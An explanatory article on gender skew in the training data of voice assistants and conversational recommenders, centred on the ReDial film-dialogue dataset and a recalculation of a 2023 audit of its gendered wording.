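# Gender bias in the training data of voice assistants and conversational agents: ReDial and other datasets

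## What does it mean for an assistant's training data to be gender-biased?

Voice assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri, and chatbots, such as ChatGPT, are programs that people use by speaking or typing in ordinary language. Their makers fit statistical models to large collections of examples, called training data, instead of writing most replies in advance. These examples include recorded speech, written dialogues, film ratings and web pages. The models reproduce patterns in the examples, including some about gender.

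"Bias" has two meanings in the research. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, define it statistically, so that text is biased if it differs by gender in ways a model could pick up, beyond plain markers such as names and pronouns. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, hold that any analysis of bias is also a moral judgement, since it treats some system behaviour as harmful. They surveyed 146 papers on bias in software for written language and found that many never explained what the harm was or who suffered it.

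"Gender skew", a more modest term, means an unequal presence or treatment of genders in a dataset, as measured by a stated count. A skew may be accurate. More men than women have directed films, so representative conversations about directors will name more men. An accurate skew may still matter to users, depending partly on which part of the assistant uses the data.

### One request, step by step

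Suppose someone asks a smart speaker to suggest a film for tonight. In the classic design, a small model on the device detects the wake word, such as "Alexa". According to Amazon's *How our scientists are making Alexa smarter*, a speech recogniser in the company's data centres then converts the sound into text and determines when the user has stopped talking. Engineers train recognisers on transcribed recordings, such as audiobooks, meetings and volunteers reading prepared sentences.

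The assistant then has to turn the text into something software can act on, such as a type of request (recommend a film) and a time (tonight). The training data for this step consists of written commands that people have labelled by purpose. MASSIVE, a dataset Amazon published in 2022, holds over a million of them in 51 languages. One English record is a question about tonight's hockey games, with "tonight" tagged as a time of day. *Transcending the "Male Code"* (Seaborn, Chandra and Fabre, 2023) traces MASSIVE to SLURP, a collection from 2020. For SLURP, crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, made up commands for a household robot, and over 100 participants then read the commands aloud in homes and offices.

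A conversational recommender, a system that suggests items during a dialogue, can then select the film. *Tidying Up the Conversational Recommender Systems' Biases* (Moradi and Farnadi, 2023) describes the usual parts of such a system. A dialogue manager decides at each turn whether to ask another question or make a suggestion, a recommender ranks the items, and a language generator words the reply. The data includes ratings, viewing histories and conversations like those in ReDial, a set of 11,348 written dialogues about films. Operators can also store the system's own conversations and train on them, so its suggestions affect its later training data. In a general chatbot, one large language model, trained on enormous amounts of text, may both choose the film and word the reply. Finally, a speech synthesiser, which engineers build from recordings of human speakers, turns the reply into speech.

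Most practical spoken systems were still chains of this sort in early 2026, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), but some of the newest products have merged the steps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three generations of ChatGPT's voice feature. The original linked a recogniser, a language model and a synthesiser. Advanced Voice Mode used a single model to take in and produce audio, but had to wait for the user to finish speaking. GPT-Live, released in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time. It passes harder work, such as a web search, to a text model, so a text model may still choose the film. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through voice and dictation.

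The merger matters for gender because, in a chain, the model that selects the film receives only a transcript of the user's five words, without their pitch or intonation. *C3* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, lists this loss among the weaknesses of chains. A merged model receives the sound itself and could respond differently to a high voice and a low one, though it may not. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with matching chains and found one of them, Ultravox, almost indistinguishable from its chain. The models still contained information about how the words were spoken but did not use it. Qwen2-Audio, however, behaved quite differently from a chain, and the experiments predate GPT-Live, so they do not cover it.

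The makers of merged models publish little about the voices in their data. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists public internet data, data from third parties, and material from users, trainers and researchers, but does not break it down by speakers' gender. Amazon's 2025 technical report on its voice model Nova Sonic describes a "broad and diverse corpus" of speech and mentions checking performance by speaker age, gender and accent, but gives no results. Outsiders can therefore measure skews mainly in open datasets such as MASSIVE and ReDial, which may not resemble the data used to train commercial systems.

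### Four things that can be skewed

The most obvious way to measure gender bias is to compare how much of the data comes from men and how much from women. For example, men's voices might make up 70 of 100 hours of recorded commands. The balance varies a good deal between real datasets. In the film and television subtitles that Dinan and colleagues labelled, 149,000 examples had a masculine speaker and 69,000 a feminine one, while their set of Yelp reviews had about a million of each.

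A dataset with equal numbers of women and men as writers can still mention men more often. For example, 500 women and 500 men might each write a message about a favourite director, and 800 of those messages might contain "he". In Wikipedia, the same researchers counted about 10 million examples about men and 1 million about women. They also distinguish the person spoken about from the person spoken to, which is useful for assistants because the person they speak to is the user. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, points out that in languages that mark gender in their grammar, a conversational system may address every user as a man by default.

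Even with equal mentions, the words may differ. Picture a set of reviews that discusses ten actors and ten actresses, in which the men are "tough" and the women are "cute". Neither word names a gender, but people associate each with one, and researchers call this implicit gendered language. One way to find it is to compare how often a word occurs in texts about one gender with how often it occurs overall:

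P(word | gender) / P(word)

A ratio of 2 means that the word is twice as common in texts about that gender as in the whole collection. Dinan and colleagues computed this ratio for words that occurred more than 500 times in Wikipedia biographies. They found that "presiding" and "oversee" were typical of men's biographies, while "modelling" and "danced" were typical of women's. "Aground" was also typical of women's biographies but is hard to interpret as a stereotype, so a high ratio is a reason to check the sentences in which the word appears.

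The remaining skew concerns whose tastes the data records. Take 1,000 people who rate two films. Of the men, 60% like film A and 40% like film B; of the women, 30% like A and 80% like B. A system that ranks by total likes will put a different film on top depending on who did the rating:

| | Likes from 800 men and 200 women | Likes from 500 men and 500 women |
|---|---|---|
| Film A | 480 + 60 = 540 | 300 + 150 = 450 |
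| Film B | 320 + 160 = 480 | 200 + 400 = 600 |

Nobody in this data mentions gender at all, so a search for gendered words would find nothing.

### How a skew could reach a user

Training typically adjusts a model to reduce its average error over the examples. A group with fewer examples counts for less in that average, so for a recogniser trained on the 100 hours above, improving accuracy on men's speech lowers the average error more than the same improvement on women's. A language model learns to predict likely words, so if "he" usually follows "the director" in its data, the model becomes more likely to use "he" for a director in its replies. The table shows how ratings affect a model.

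Ordinary testing can miss this bias. Developers usually divide a dataset into a training split, from which the model learns, a development split, for checking progress between rounds of training, and a test split, for the final evaluation. (MASSIVE has all three; ReDial has only training and test splits.) If the test split comes from the same lopsided collection, it is lopsided too. If a recogniser gets 5% of men's words wrong and 10% of women's, its overall error on a test split with 70% men's speech is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5%, which doesn't show that the error rate for women is twice the rate for men.

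A skew could reach a user in these ways, but a count in a dataset cannot establish that it did. Developers mix one dataset with others, filter the mixture, and often start from a model already trained on far more text than any dialogue dataset contains. Later steps can also increase or reduce the skew. Moradi and Farnadi note that the parts of a conversational recommender may amplify or reduce one another's biases. They speculate that a user who can reply "no, something less obvious" may steer the system away from its usual recommendations. A model can also be more skewed than its data, which researchers call amplification.

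A difference in how well an assistant works for women and men also does not show that skewed training data caused it. A speech recogniser trained on equal hours of speech from both might still do worse for women if their recordings were harder to recognise for another reason, such as poorer microphones. To show that a skew caused the difference, someone would have to train the same model once on the original data and once with the skew removed, keep everything else fixed, and compare the results. Outsiders cannot do that with a commercial assistant.

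### Representational and allocational harm

If the skew in the training data carries over into an assistant's behaviour, it can cause two kinds of harm. The standard terms for them, which Blodgett and colleagues took from earlier work, are representational and allocational harm. A representational harm arises when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. An assistant that calls every director "he", or describes actresses only by their looks, causes this kind of harm. An allocational harm arises when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, typically credit or jobs. A worse film suggestion is a very small allocational harm, but the same techniques can be used to recommend jobs.

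Poor speech recognition is harder to classify as either representational or allocational harm. Blodgett and colleagues classified differences in performance as representational harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) treats them as a separate category, "capability fairness", and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) likewise lists quality of service as a third dimension. A user whose request fails receives worse service, so the harm to her is closer to allocational.

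The two kinds of harm need not occur together. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* calls allocational bias a direct consequence of representational bias. That seems too strong for assistants, because the film ratings in the table lead to unequal suggestions without portraying anyone. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* makes a more defensible claim, that portrayal often contributes to unequal allocation and can also do harm by itself.

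In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's behaviour from its effects. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure are behaviours, and the harm is their effect, above all the further entrenchment of a social hierarchy. Praise can stereotype too. On their account, the entrenchment happens as soon as the system generates the output, while people's beliefs may change later. A single stereotyped answer can therefore be enough to cause harm, but a skewed dataset causes none before it has led to any output.

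Researchers have often cited harms from bias without measuring them. In a 2020 survey by Blodgett and colleagues, 30 of the 146 papers gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many of the papers justified studying stereotypes by pointing to hypothetical later effects, such as on the sorting of job applications, that nobody had measured. The survey did not cover speech.

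### The limits of gender labels

All these counts require knowing each person's gender. The most direct way to find out is to ask. Where nobody asked, researchers infer it from a name, a pronoun or the pitch of a voice, and these can disagree. For example, a non-binary speaker called Alex might have a voice pitched at 160 hertz and be called "she" by a colleague. The name doesn't indicate a gender, the pronoun contradicts Alex's own description, and the pitch falls between 145 and 175 hertz, a range that people find difficult to classify as female or male, according to Gendered Innovations. Gendered terms are also unreliable, since a word like "guys" often refers to a mixed group. Seaborn and colleagues repeat a warning by the language researchers Cao and Daumé against inferring a person's gender from such terms.

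Datasets often lack the information needed to tell the gender of the people who contributed to them. The published sample records of MASSIVE identify each worker by number but don't give a gender, so readers can't tell from them whether women or men wrote the commands. Dinan and colleagues took roughly 130,000 examples from ConvAI2, a set of small-talk dialogues, and the speaker's gender was unknown in 86,000 of them. Software can guess gender, but not very accurately. The classifier they trained to label the gender of the person speaking, the person addressed and the person discussed was right 67% of the time on average.

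Most resources also record only two genders. The dictionaries that Seaborn and colleagues used to count gendered language in MASSIVE and ReDial sort gendered words into masculine and feminine, with no category for any other gender. Dinan and colleagues used four labels: masculine, feminine, neutral and unknown. But their neutral label groups non-binary people with characters that have no gender by definition, such as a magic tree, and they tested their classifiers only on masculine and feminine examples. Most of the resulting figures therefore leave out non-binary people, whatever their share among the people who wrote the data or use the assistants.

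## What is ReDial, and how do systems learn from it?

ReDial, short for "recommendations through dialog", contains 11,348 English conversations in which one person asks for a film and another suggests some. Researchers in Montreal built the dataset because they knew of no large public collection of real conversations of this kind. *Towards Deep Conversational Recommendations* (Li, Kahou and colleagues, 2018) describes three earlier sources: dialogues that software generated from film ratings, film discussions on the web forum Reddit among people who did not necessarily want a suggestion, and an older doctoral project that collected only 24 conversations.

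### How the researchers collected it

Li and colleagues recruited crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paired people who were online at the same time. One, the seeker, described the films they liked and asked for suggestions, while the other, the recommender, tried to work out the seeker's taste and proposed films. They instructed workers to discuss only films, mention at least four different ones, exchange at least ten or so messages and use formal language, though some still wrote "lol". Each worker earned 50 cents per completed conversation. Workers had to be in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia or New Zealand, and have more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%.

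When workers typed "@", they could search a list of film titles, mostly from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. This let the researchers record which film a worker meant. Both workers also filled in a form about every film, stating who had brought it up, whether the seeker had seen it and whether the seeker liked it. Because both workers answered the same questions about the seeker, disagreement between their forms could be a sign of careless work. The researchers then removed conversations that were unfinished, offensive or about the task itself.

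Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ReDial (Recommendation Dialogues)* reproduces one conversation, number 391, in full. The seeker likes animated films such as *The Triplets of Belleville*, *Waking Life* and *Mary and Max*, and wants "anything artistic". The recommender suggests *The Boss Baby*, about a baby who works for a company. The seeker says it seems like a nice comedy but asks for something with more depth, and the recommender suggests *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within*. The exchange takes about ten minutes. Both participants recorded on their forms that the seeker had seen neither film and liked both, so "liked" can mean only that a film sounded appealing.

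The two workers in this conversation give no hint of their gender, and the only person they name is the actor Alec Baldwin. Film titles appear as numbers in the released text, so a program that counts names in the messages will miss "Mary" and "Max" unless someone first restores the titles.

Li and colleagues published statistics for 10,006 conversations, which now form the training split. These conversations contain 182,150 messages by 956 workers and 51,699 film mentions, 35,421 of them suggestions by the recommender. Seekers liked 81% of the films, disliked 4.9% and did not say whether they liked the rest. The test split has another 1,342 conversations. According to the ReDial project's website, different workers wrote these later, in May and June 2018, so the total number of workers is probably higher than 956. *From "Strings" to "Things" for Personal Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives the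 total as over a thousand.

### What nobody can test without the workers' gender

Li and colleagues do not report the workers' gender, and the released files do not contain it. The project's website lists every field: the conversation number, an ID for each worker, the messages with their times, the films, and the two forms. The Hugging Face loading script has the same fields, and none of them gives gender, age or country. The Hugging Face dataset card has a heading for discussing biases, with only placeholder text under it.

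Without this information, nobody can tell whether women or men wrote more of ReDial, whether they asked for different films, or whether a system's suggestions match the tastes of women in the test split as well as those of men. Publishing the number of women and men would only partly help, because workers could take part many times. The 956 workers filled about 20,000 roles, or 21 each on average. If half of them were women who averaged 14 conversations, and the men averaged 28, men would have filled two-thirds of the roles.

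Guessing from the messages would not help much, since a seeker who mentions a husband could be a woman or a man.

Researchers can still count gendered words in the messages, as Seaborn and colleagues did in 2023. They can also use the identification numbers to see whether a few prolific workers account for a pattern. To study the films' casts and directors, they have to link the titles to another database, since ReDial doesn't include that information.

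### How the first system chose a film and wrote a reply

Li and colleagues used the conversations to build a system that writes the recommender's next message. They considered 10,000 conversations too few to train it from scratch, so they trained some parts on other data first. A skew in its replies could therefore come from that other data rather than from ReDial.

The system starts with an encoder, a neural network that reads each message word by word and converts it into a list of numbers. It adds an extra number, 1 or −1, to show which of the two people sent the message. Another network then combines the lists into a summary of the conversation so far. For the encoder's lowest layer, the researchers used GenSen, a model already trained on several language tasks, and froze it so that training on ReDial could not change it. Any association between words and gender that GenSen had learned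 would remain in that layer, although later layers might counteract it.

Next, the system estimates whether the seeker has seen and liked each film mentioned so far, because real users would not fill in forms. Li and colleagues trained this part on the workers' answers. So few answers were "disliked" that a model could score well by always predicting "liked", and the researchers therefore gave more weight to errors on the rare answers. Nobody can make the same correction for gender without knowing the workers' genders. If women and men praise films in different words, and one group wrote less of the data, the model's estimates may be wrong more often for that group.

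These estimates go to a ranking model called an autoencoder. It takes a list with one place for every film, most of them empty, compresses it into a shorter list, and expands that into a predicted rating for every film. Li and colleagues trained it on MovieLens, a research collection that then held 26 million ratings of 46,000 films by 270,000 people. They hid some of each person's ratings and had the model predict all of them, which prepared it for new users who have mentioned only two or three films. Training minimised this quantity:

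Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ‖θ‖²

The sum covers every rating in the training data, and the other term discourages large values of the model's parameters, θ, with a strength set by λ. Someone who rated 500 films contributes 100 times as many terms to the sum as someone who rated five. If men gave most of the ratings, their tastes would count for more, whatever the gender balance in ReDial. The gender balance of MovieLens may therefore matter more at this step than that of the crowdworkers.

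Li and colleagues tested how much MovieLens helped by predicting ReDial's likes and dislikes with and without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model's typical error (the root mean square) was 0.33 without MovieLens and 0.28 with it. Seekers liked about 94% of the films for which they said whether they liked them, and on data with that balance, predicting 0.94 every time would give an error of only about 0.23. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the model could tell one person's taste from another's.

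Finally, a decoder writes the reply one item at a time, and each item is either an ordinary word or a film title. A small network acts as a switch and sets the probability, d, that the next item is a word:

P(next item is a given word) = d × P(word, according to the decoder)

P(next item is a given film) = (1 − d) × P(film, according to the ranking model)

After "have you seen", for example, d might fall to 0.1. A film to which the ranking model assigns a probability of 20% would then have a 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% chance of coming next.

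During training, the system always learned to produce the human recommender's next message, and the seekers' messages served only as input. Gendered wording in recommenders' messages could therefore pass directly into the system's replies. A word count over all of ReDial combines both roles, so it does not measure exactly what such a system learns to write.

Li and colleagues printed sample replies from their system and from HRED, a general dialogue model they used for comparison. HRED's samples describe a film as being about "a man" five times and never as being about a woman. This could indicate gender bias, but four of the five replies recommend *Foxcatcher*, whose main characters are men, and there are too few samples to estimate how often HRED does this.

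In this design, the text of the conversation has little influence on which film the system picks. Li and colleagues point out that the system could not help someone who just asks for "a good sci-fi movie", because the ranking depends on the films mentioned. When they also based the ranking on the conversation, the model fitted its training examples too closely. The same limitation removes one way for gender bias to affect the recommendations. A seeker who writes "my girlfriend and I" would get the same ranking as one who writes "my boyfriend and I" if both name the same films and the system estimates the same likes and dislikes. A skew in the ratings could still affect the recommendations both seekers get.

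The researchers also had ten participants rank replies at 56 points in real conversations. In the 560 rankings, which allowed ties, the human reply came first 349 times, their system's 267 times and HRED's 223 times. The rankings measured general quality, so they could not show whether the system served women and men equally well.

### What language models changed

Later systems let the text influence the choice of film. *Multi-Task End-to-End Training Improves Conversational Recommendation* (Ram, Kuzmin and colleagues at Google Research, 2023) used a single model to choose films and write replies. It started from T5, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Each training example paired the conversation so far with the recommender's next message, and the model processed film titles as ordinary words. It could therefore learn what kind of film to suggest when a user asks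 for a romantic comedy. It could also learn to suggest different films after "my girlfriend" and "my boyfriend" if its training text contained that pattern.

The approach improved accuracy: the films the model named in its replies matched a human recommender's suggestion 6.9% of the time, compared with 0.7% for Li and colleagues' system. But the approach also made the source of any skew harder to trace. Only a quarter of the examples in this stage of training came from ReDial. The rest trained the model to continue a list of films that one MovieLens user had rated highly, to name a film that fits a set of descriptive tags, and to continue film reviews from IMDb. Each source has its own contributors, and T5 already had associations from its earlier training.

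Developers have a reason to keep adding ratings from elsewhere, because conversation datasets rarely record what each user chose before. In *A Framework for Generating Conversational Recommendation Datasets from Behavioral Interactions*, Chhetri, Maji and colleagues (2025) reviewed ReDial and its successors, which include Chinese dialogues, customer-service chats and Reddit conversations, and found virtually none with this history. Li and colleagues likewise treated every ReDial conversation as a separate new user when they tested their ranking model.

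Some recent work tests models on ReDial without training them on it. *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (2026) gave large language models the films a seeker liked and the text of the conversation, with the accepted suggestions blanked out, and asked for ten titles. The models relied on this input and their earlier training. A skew in ReDial cannot affect such suggestions through training on its conversations, but an unbalanced test split could still hide poorer results for women. Other studies still train on ReDial as well. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026), for instance, adapted a language model with 8,631 of its conversations.

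### How good the benchmark is

Kostric and Balog (2026), in *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset*, call ReDial by far the most widely used dataset of its kind, with over 600 citations. They re-ran seven systems under the same conditions. The usual measure, Recall@1, is roughly how often the film a system ranks first is one the human recommender suggested at that point. Recall@50 counts a suggested film anywhere in the system's top 50.

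The main problem is that human recommenders often repeat a film already mentioned, and the standard test counts the repeat as a new suggestion. In almost 12% of test turns, the "correct" answer includes a film already in the conversation. Kostric and Balog therefore rescored the systems after removing repeated films from the answers. They also tried a simple rule that lists only the films already mentioned, most recent mention first. The table shows three of the seven systems and the rule.

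| | Recall@1, repeats included | Recall@1, new films only | Recall@50, repeats included | Recall@50, new films only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniCRS | 4.9% | 2.4% | 42.1% | 33.5% |
| MESE | 3.2% | 2.5% | 38.1% | 36.1% |
| ReFICR | 4.9% | 1.8% | 50.7% | 46.5% |
| Rule that repeats films | 4.3% | 0% | 9.0% | 0% |

Most systems lost about half of their Recall@1, which is why repetition is said to account for nearly half of reported accuracy. The losses at Recall@50 were much smaller, so this finding does not apply to every measure. Still, the rule beat three of the seven trained systems at Recall@1, although it contains no information about films or people. ReFICR, which uses a much larger language model than the other two systems in the table, had the best Recall@50 but was worse than both at naming a new film first.

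The published scores were also hard to reproduce. When Kostric and Balog followed the original procedures as closely as they could, five of the seven systems differed from their reported Recall@1 by more than 10%. Using the medium version of the language model GPT-2 instead of the small one generally raised accuracy, so some apparent advances may come from larger models rather than better designs.

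These weaknesses complicate any experiment on gender. Suppose someone rewrote ReDial's messages to balance the gendered words, retrained a system and found that Recall@1 was unchanged. The system could still have become worse at suggesting new films, because much of the score in both versions would come from copying titles mentioned earlier. Recall would also not show whether the replies had become less gendered, because it measures only which films are recommended.

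### Has a commercial assistant learned from ReDial?

There is no public evidence that a company has trained a commercial assistant on ReDial, although Google and IBM helped fund the collection and some of the dataset's creators worked at Microsoft Research. The closest thing to commercial use is Ram and colleagues' model at Google, which was a research experiment. Microsoft Research's *ReDial*, an article about the dataset, mentions Microsoft's assistant Cortana only as an example of a chatbot for fixed tasks, and describes the first ReDial system as "by no means perfect". Seaborn and colleagues say that ReDial is geared towards training virtual assistants, which describes its purpose but does not show that any product uses it.

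A company could legally use ReDial, because its licence, CC BY 4.0, allows commercial use if the user credits the source. MovieLens-25M, the version that Ram and colleagues used, is available only for non-commercial research, according to *SimInter* (2026), which used both datasets. A company that wanted to build a product in the same way would need permission to use MovieLens-25M or ratings from another source.

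Anyone can download ReDial, so it could also have entered a commercial chatbot's training data without the company disclosing it. Kostric and Balog raise this possibility for GPT-2 and a related dialogue model, both released after ReDial. If today's chatbots were trained on ReDial, its 1.4 million words would be a tiny part of their training text, and any effect on how they speak about women and men would be very hard to isolate.

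## Does the wording of ReDial lean masculine or feminine?

ReDial's wording leans slightly masculine, according to the 2023 audit by Seaborn and colleagues, but their first count found a strong feminine lean. The direction changed when they removed 44 words they judged ambiguous, and removing a few more changes it again.

The audit covered ReDial and MASSIVE, a set of commands for voice assistants. The researchers thought earlier work had concentrated on stereotypes of women and on abusive language, and they wanted to know whether masculinity is also the default in such datasets in subtler ways. In Study 1 they counted implicitly gendered language, such as "tough" and "cute", and in Study 2 they counted pronouns, names and openly gendered words such as "husband".

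### Why they compared ReDial with MASSIVE

Seaborn's team chose MASSIVE because it was new, free and likely to become widely used. Amazon had released it in April 2022, and an international competition used it. ReDial dates from 2018, when researchers were only beginning to pay attention to gender bias, so MASSIVE might be less biased.

The age gap between ReDial and MASSIVE is smaller than it looks, because MASSIVE's English text is older than the dataset itself. Professional translators turned the English commands in SLURP into 50 other languages for MASSIVE (FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues, 2022, *MASSIVE*). Crowdworkers had written those commands in response to 200 prompts, such as how they would ask for the time or set an alarm (Bastianelli, Vanzo and colleagues, 2020, *SLURP*). The commands first came out in 2019, a year after ReDial.

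The two datasets also contain very different kinds of talk. MASSIVE's English part has 113,979 words, about seven per command, and consists mostly of questions and instructions to a device. FitzGerald's team point out that people rarely make statements to an assistant, such as telling it that it is raining. ReDial has twelve times as many words and consists of conversations in which two people tell each other what they think of films. Any difference in gendered wording could therefore come from the subject and the situation rather than the year.

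MASSIVE and ReDial also have different uses in training. Developers use MASSIVE to teach a system to recognize what a user wants, so its commands do not serve as models for the system's replies. If the commands mentioned dogs far more often than cats, a system might get better at understanding requests about dogs, but it would not learn to talk about them. The recommenders' messages in ReDial, however, serve as models for replies. Seaborn and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to separate data that teaches assistants how to speak from data that teaches them how people may speak to them.

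Neither SLURP nor MASSIVE gives the gender of the people who wrote its sentences. SLURP does report the gender of the 177 people who read its commands aloud. Of these, 37.3% were female, 32.2% were male, and the gender of the rest is unknown. But they read sentences written by others, and MASSIVE contains only the text, not the recordings.

The audit covered only the English part of MASSIVE, which has 51 languages. Translators sometimes had to choose a grammatical gender where English marks none, so the other versions could contain gendered forms that the English lacks. FitzGerald's team do not discuss gender bias.

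### Two word lists made for other purposes

The auditors needed lists of words labeled by gender to count gendered language automatically. They found only two lists of implicitly gendered words, and neither came from research on conversation.

Roberts and Utych published their word list in *Linking Gender, Language, and Partisanship* (2020) to study political speech. They had 175 crowdworkers rate words on a scale from 1 (feminine) to 7 (masculine), with 4 as neutral. The looser of two cutoffs labels words masculine at 5 or above and feminine at 3 or below, which yields 77 masculine and 36 feminine words. The stricter one requires a rating above 5.5 or below 2.5, which leaves 30 masculine and 8 feminine words.

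The labels depend partly on who rated the words. Roberts and Utych found that Republican men were the most likely to rate words as masculine. Raters also tended to see masculine words as dominant and negative. Still, when applied to political language, which the list was built to study, the ratings showed that Republican presidents used more masculine language in their State of the Union addresses than Democratic presidents did.

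The audit also discarded information by giving every word past the cut-off the same weight. genCountR's *Data from Gendered Language Dictionary Developed by Roberts and Utych (2019)*, part of a software package's documentation, describes 701 words with their average ratings. A researcher could use these ratings to give a strongly feminine word more weight than a mildly feminine one.

Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) compiled the other list for a study of hiring, *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*. They drew on earlier psychological lists of masculine and feminine traits, and of words about leadership and independence or caring and cooperation. The list has 42 masculine entries, such as "confident" and "compet*", and 40 feminine ones, such as "kind", "quiet*" and "warm*". The asterisk stands for any ending, so "compet*" covers both "compete"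 and "competitive".

This list also worked in the setting it was made for, job advertisements. In 493 online advertisements, Gaucher and colleagues found that masculine words made up 0.97% of the text for jobs held mostly by men and 0.70% for jobs held mostly by women. The share of feminine words did not clearly differ. The researchers then wrote pairs of advertisements for the same job, one in masculine wording and one in feminine. Readers guessed that 43% of the workers were women when the wording was masculine and 49% when it was feminine. In further experiments, women found the masculine versions less appealing.

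These experiments are the best reason to care about implicit gendered language, but they used advertisements with a very high proportion of gendered words. Masculine words made up 8.4% of the text in the masculine advertisements, or about one word in twelve.

### The first count

Seaborn and colleagues registered their plan publicly in August 2022, before analysing the data. Their software removed very common words, such as "and", and counted how often the listed words occurred in what remained. With both lists combined, ReDial had 1,787 occurrences of masculine words and 14,910 of feminine words, which together made up 1.2% of its words. MASSIVE had 106 masculine and 152 feminine occurrences.

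The two lists gave different degrees of imbalance in ReDial. The political list, with its looser cut-off, gave 1,696 masculine and 10,724 feminine hits, and the job-advertisement list gave 91 and 4,237. (The paper's summary tables swap the last two figures, but its running text and word counts both support the order given here.) With the stricter cut-off, the political list alone gave 989 masculine and 831 feminine hits, a slight masculine lean.

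"Love" (6,462 occurrences), "kind" (3,801) and "hope" (3,028) account for 13,291 of the 14,910 feminine hits, or 89%. Without them, the feminine count drops to 1,619, slightly below the masculine count.

The auditors checked the words in the conversations and found that most of these hits had little to do with femininity. People used "love" mainly to express a preference, as in "I do love scary movies". "Kind" almost always meant "type", as in "what kind of music?" In a job advertisement, "kind" would probably describe a person, so it made sense on the hiring list. The audit does not discuss "hope" in detail, but many workers presumably wrote something like "hope you enjoy it" in conversations that ended with a suggestion.

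Women may use "love" in this sense more often than men do. If so, the word would be evidence about who wrote ReDial, but not about how the dataset portrays anyone. Nobody can check this without knowing the workers' gender.

### The list of ambiguous words

The first results did not convince the auditors, so they made a third list, AVA ("Ambiguity for Virtual Assistants"), to correct the other two. A word qualified if it was listed as gendered in one of the dictionaries, occurred in ReDial or MASSIVE, and had at least one use related to assistants that lacked the expected gendered meaning. For example, "warm" is on the feminine list, but people who talk to assistants almost always use it to ask about the weather.

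The first author read through the datasets and picked candidate words. All three authors then separately rated each candidate as ambiguous or not, and discussed disagreements until they agreed. They selected 44 of the initial 185 words, of which the dictionaries had labelled 26 masculine and 18 feminine. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.988, where 1 is perfect agreement, but do not make clear whether they calculated it before or after the discussions.

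If a word had even one ungendered use, the auditors put it on the list and removed all its uses from both datasets. "Power", for example, refers to electricity in MASSIVE, but in ReDial it can describe a character, and the auditors give "all-powerful Hela" as a possibly masculine example. A word that is informative in ReDial's conversations about films can therefore be excluded because people use it differently in MASSIVE.

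AVA contains more masculine words than feminine ones, but removing it reduced the feminine count far more. In ReDial, the masculine count fell by 443 hits (25%) and the feminine count by 13,782 (92%). Both datasets now leaned masculine, with 1,344 masculine and 1,128 feminine hits left in ReDial, and 54 masculine and 12 feminine hits left in MASSIVE.

The main objection to AVA is that the auditors created it after seeing the first results. That doesn't make the correction wrong, since a count that treats "what kind of music?" as feminine language is plainly faulty. The dictionaries also disagreed, which was a reason to look again whichever way the results leaned. But the auditors had to judge which words to remove when they already knew the counts, and several reasonable choices would have given different answers. A stronger test would apply AVA, unchanged, to a dataset that wasn't used to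 create it.

### Working through the significance test

Seaborn and colleagues used a chi-square test to check whether the remaining difference could be due to chance. The test compares the observed counts with those one would expect if there were no lean. ReDial had 2,472 hits left, so an even split would give 1,236 of each:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

χ² = (1,344 − 1,236)² / 1,236 + (1,128 − 1,236)² / 1,236 = 9.437 + 9.437 = 18.87

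Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. If each hit were an independent coin toss, a gap at least this large would occur about once in 70,000 attempts.

The difference is statistically significant but small. Of the remaining hits, 54% are masculine and 46% are feminine. That is a surplus of 216 masculine words, or about one for every 53 conversations. The remaining masculine words make up roughly one in a thousand words in ReDial, a far smaller share than in the job-advertisement experiments. The auditors acknowledge that gendered language is rare in both datasets and that they cannot tell what effect it has.

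The lean is also weaker in ReDial's training split, which systems learn from, than in its much smaller test split. The training split has 1,217 masculine and 1,059 feminine hits, so 53% are masculine. The test split has 127 masculine and 69 feminine hits, so 65% are masculine.

### A few words decide the direction

The remaining masculine hits include "man" (365) and "guy" (300), and the feminine ones include "woman" (141). These words are openly gendered, so they do not belong in a count of implicit gendered language. They were on the political list because its raters had found them gendered. Study 2 counts them again among its openly gendered words, so the two studies' results for ReDial rest partly on the same evidence.

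Without these three words, the count is 679 masculine to 987 feminine. Seaborn's team did not make this calculation, but it follows from their published word counts. The same chi-square test gives 56.9, a more significant result than theirs and in the opposite direction.

The new result is no more reliable, because "cute" alone accounts for 553 of the 987 feminine hits. The published counts don't show whether people were calling actresses, cartoon animals or whole films cute. The table shows how the balance in ReDial changes depending on which words are counted.

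| Words counted | Masculine hits | Feminine hits | Masculine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dictionaries (published result) | 1,787 | 14,910 | 11% |
| Without "love", "kind" and "hope" (recalculated) | 1,787 | 1,619 | 52% |
| Without the AVA words (published result) | 1,344 | 1,128 | 54% |
| Without the AVA words, "man", "guy" and "woman" (recalculated) | 679 | 987 | 41% |
| The same, also without "cute" (recalculated) | 679 | 434 | 61% |

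The stricter version of the political list has the same problem. It produced a masculine lean before anyone had thought of AVA, which is a point in the auditors' favour. But "man" and "guy" make up 665 of its 989 masculine hits. Removing those two words and "woman" leaves 324 masculine and 690 feminine hits, and most of the feminine ones are again "cute".

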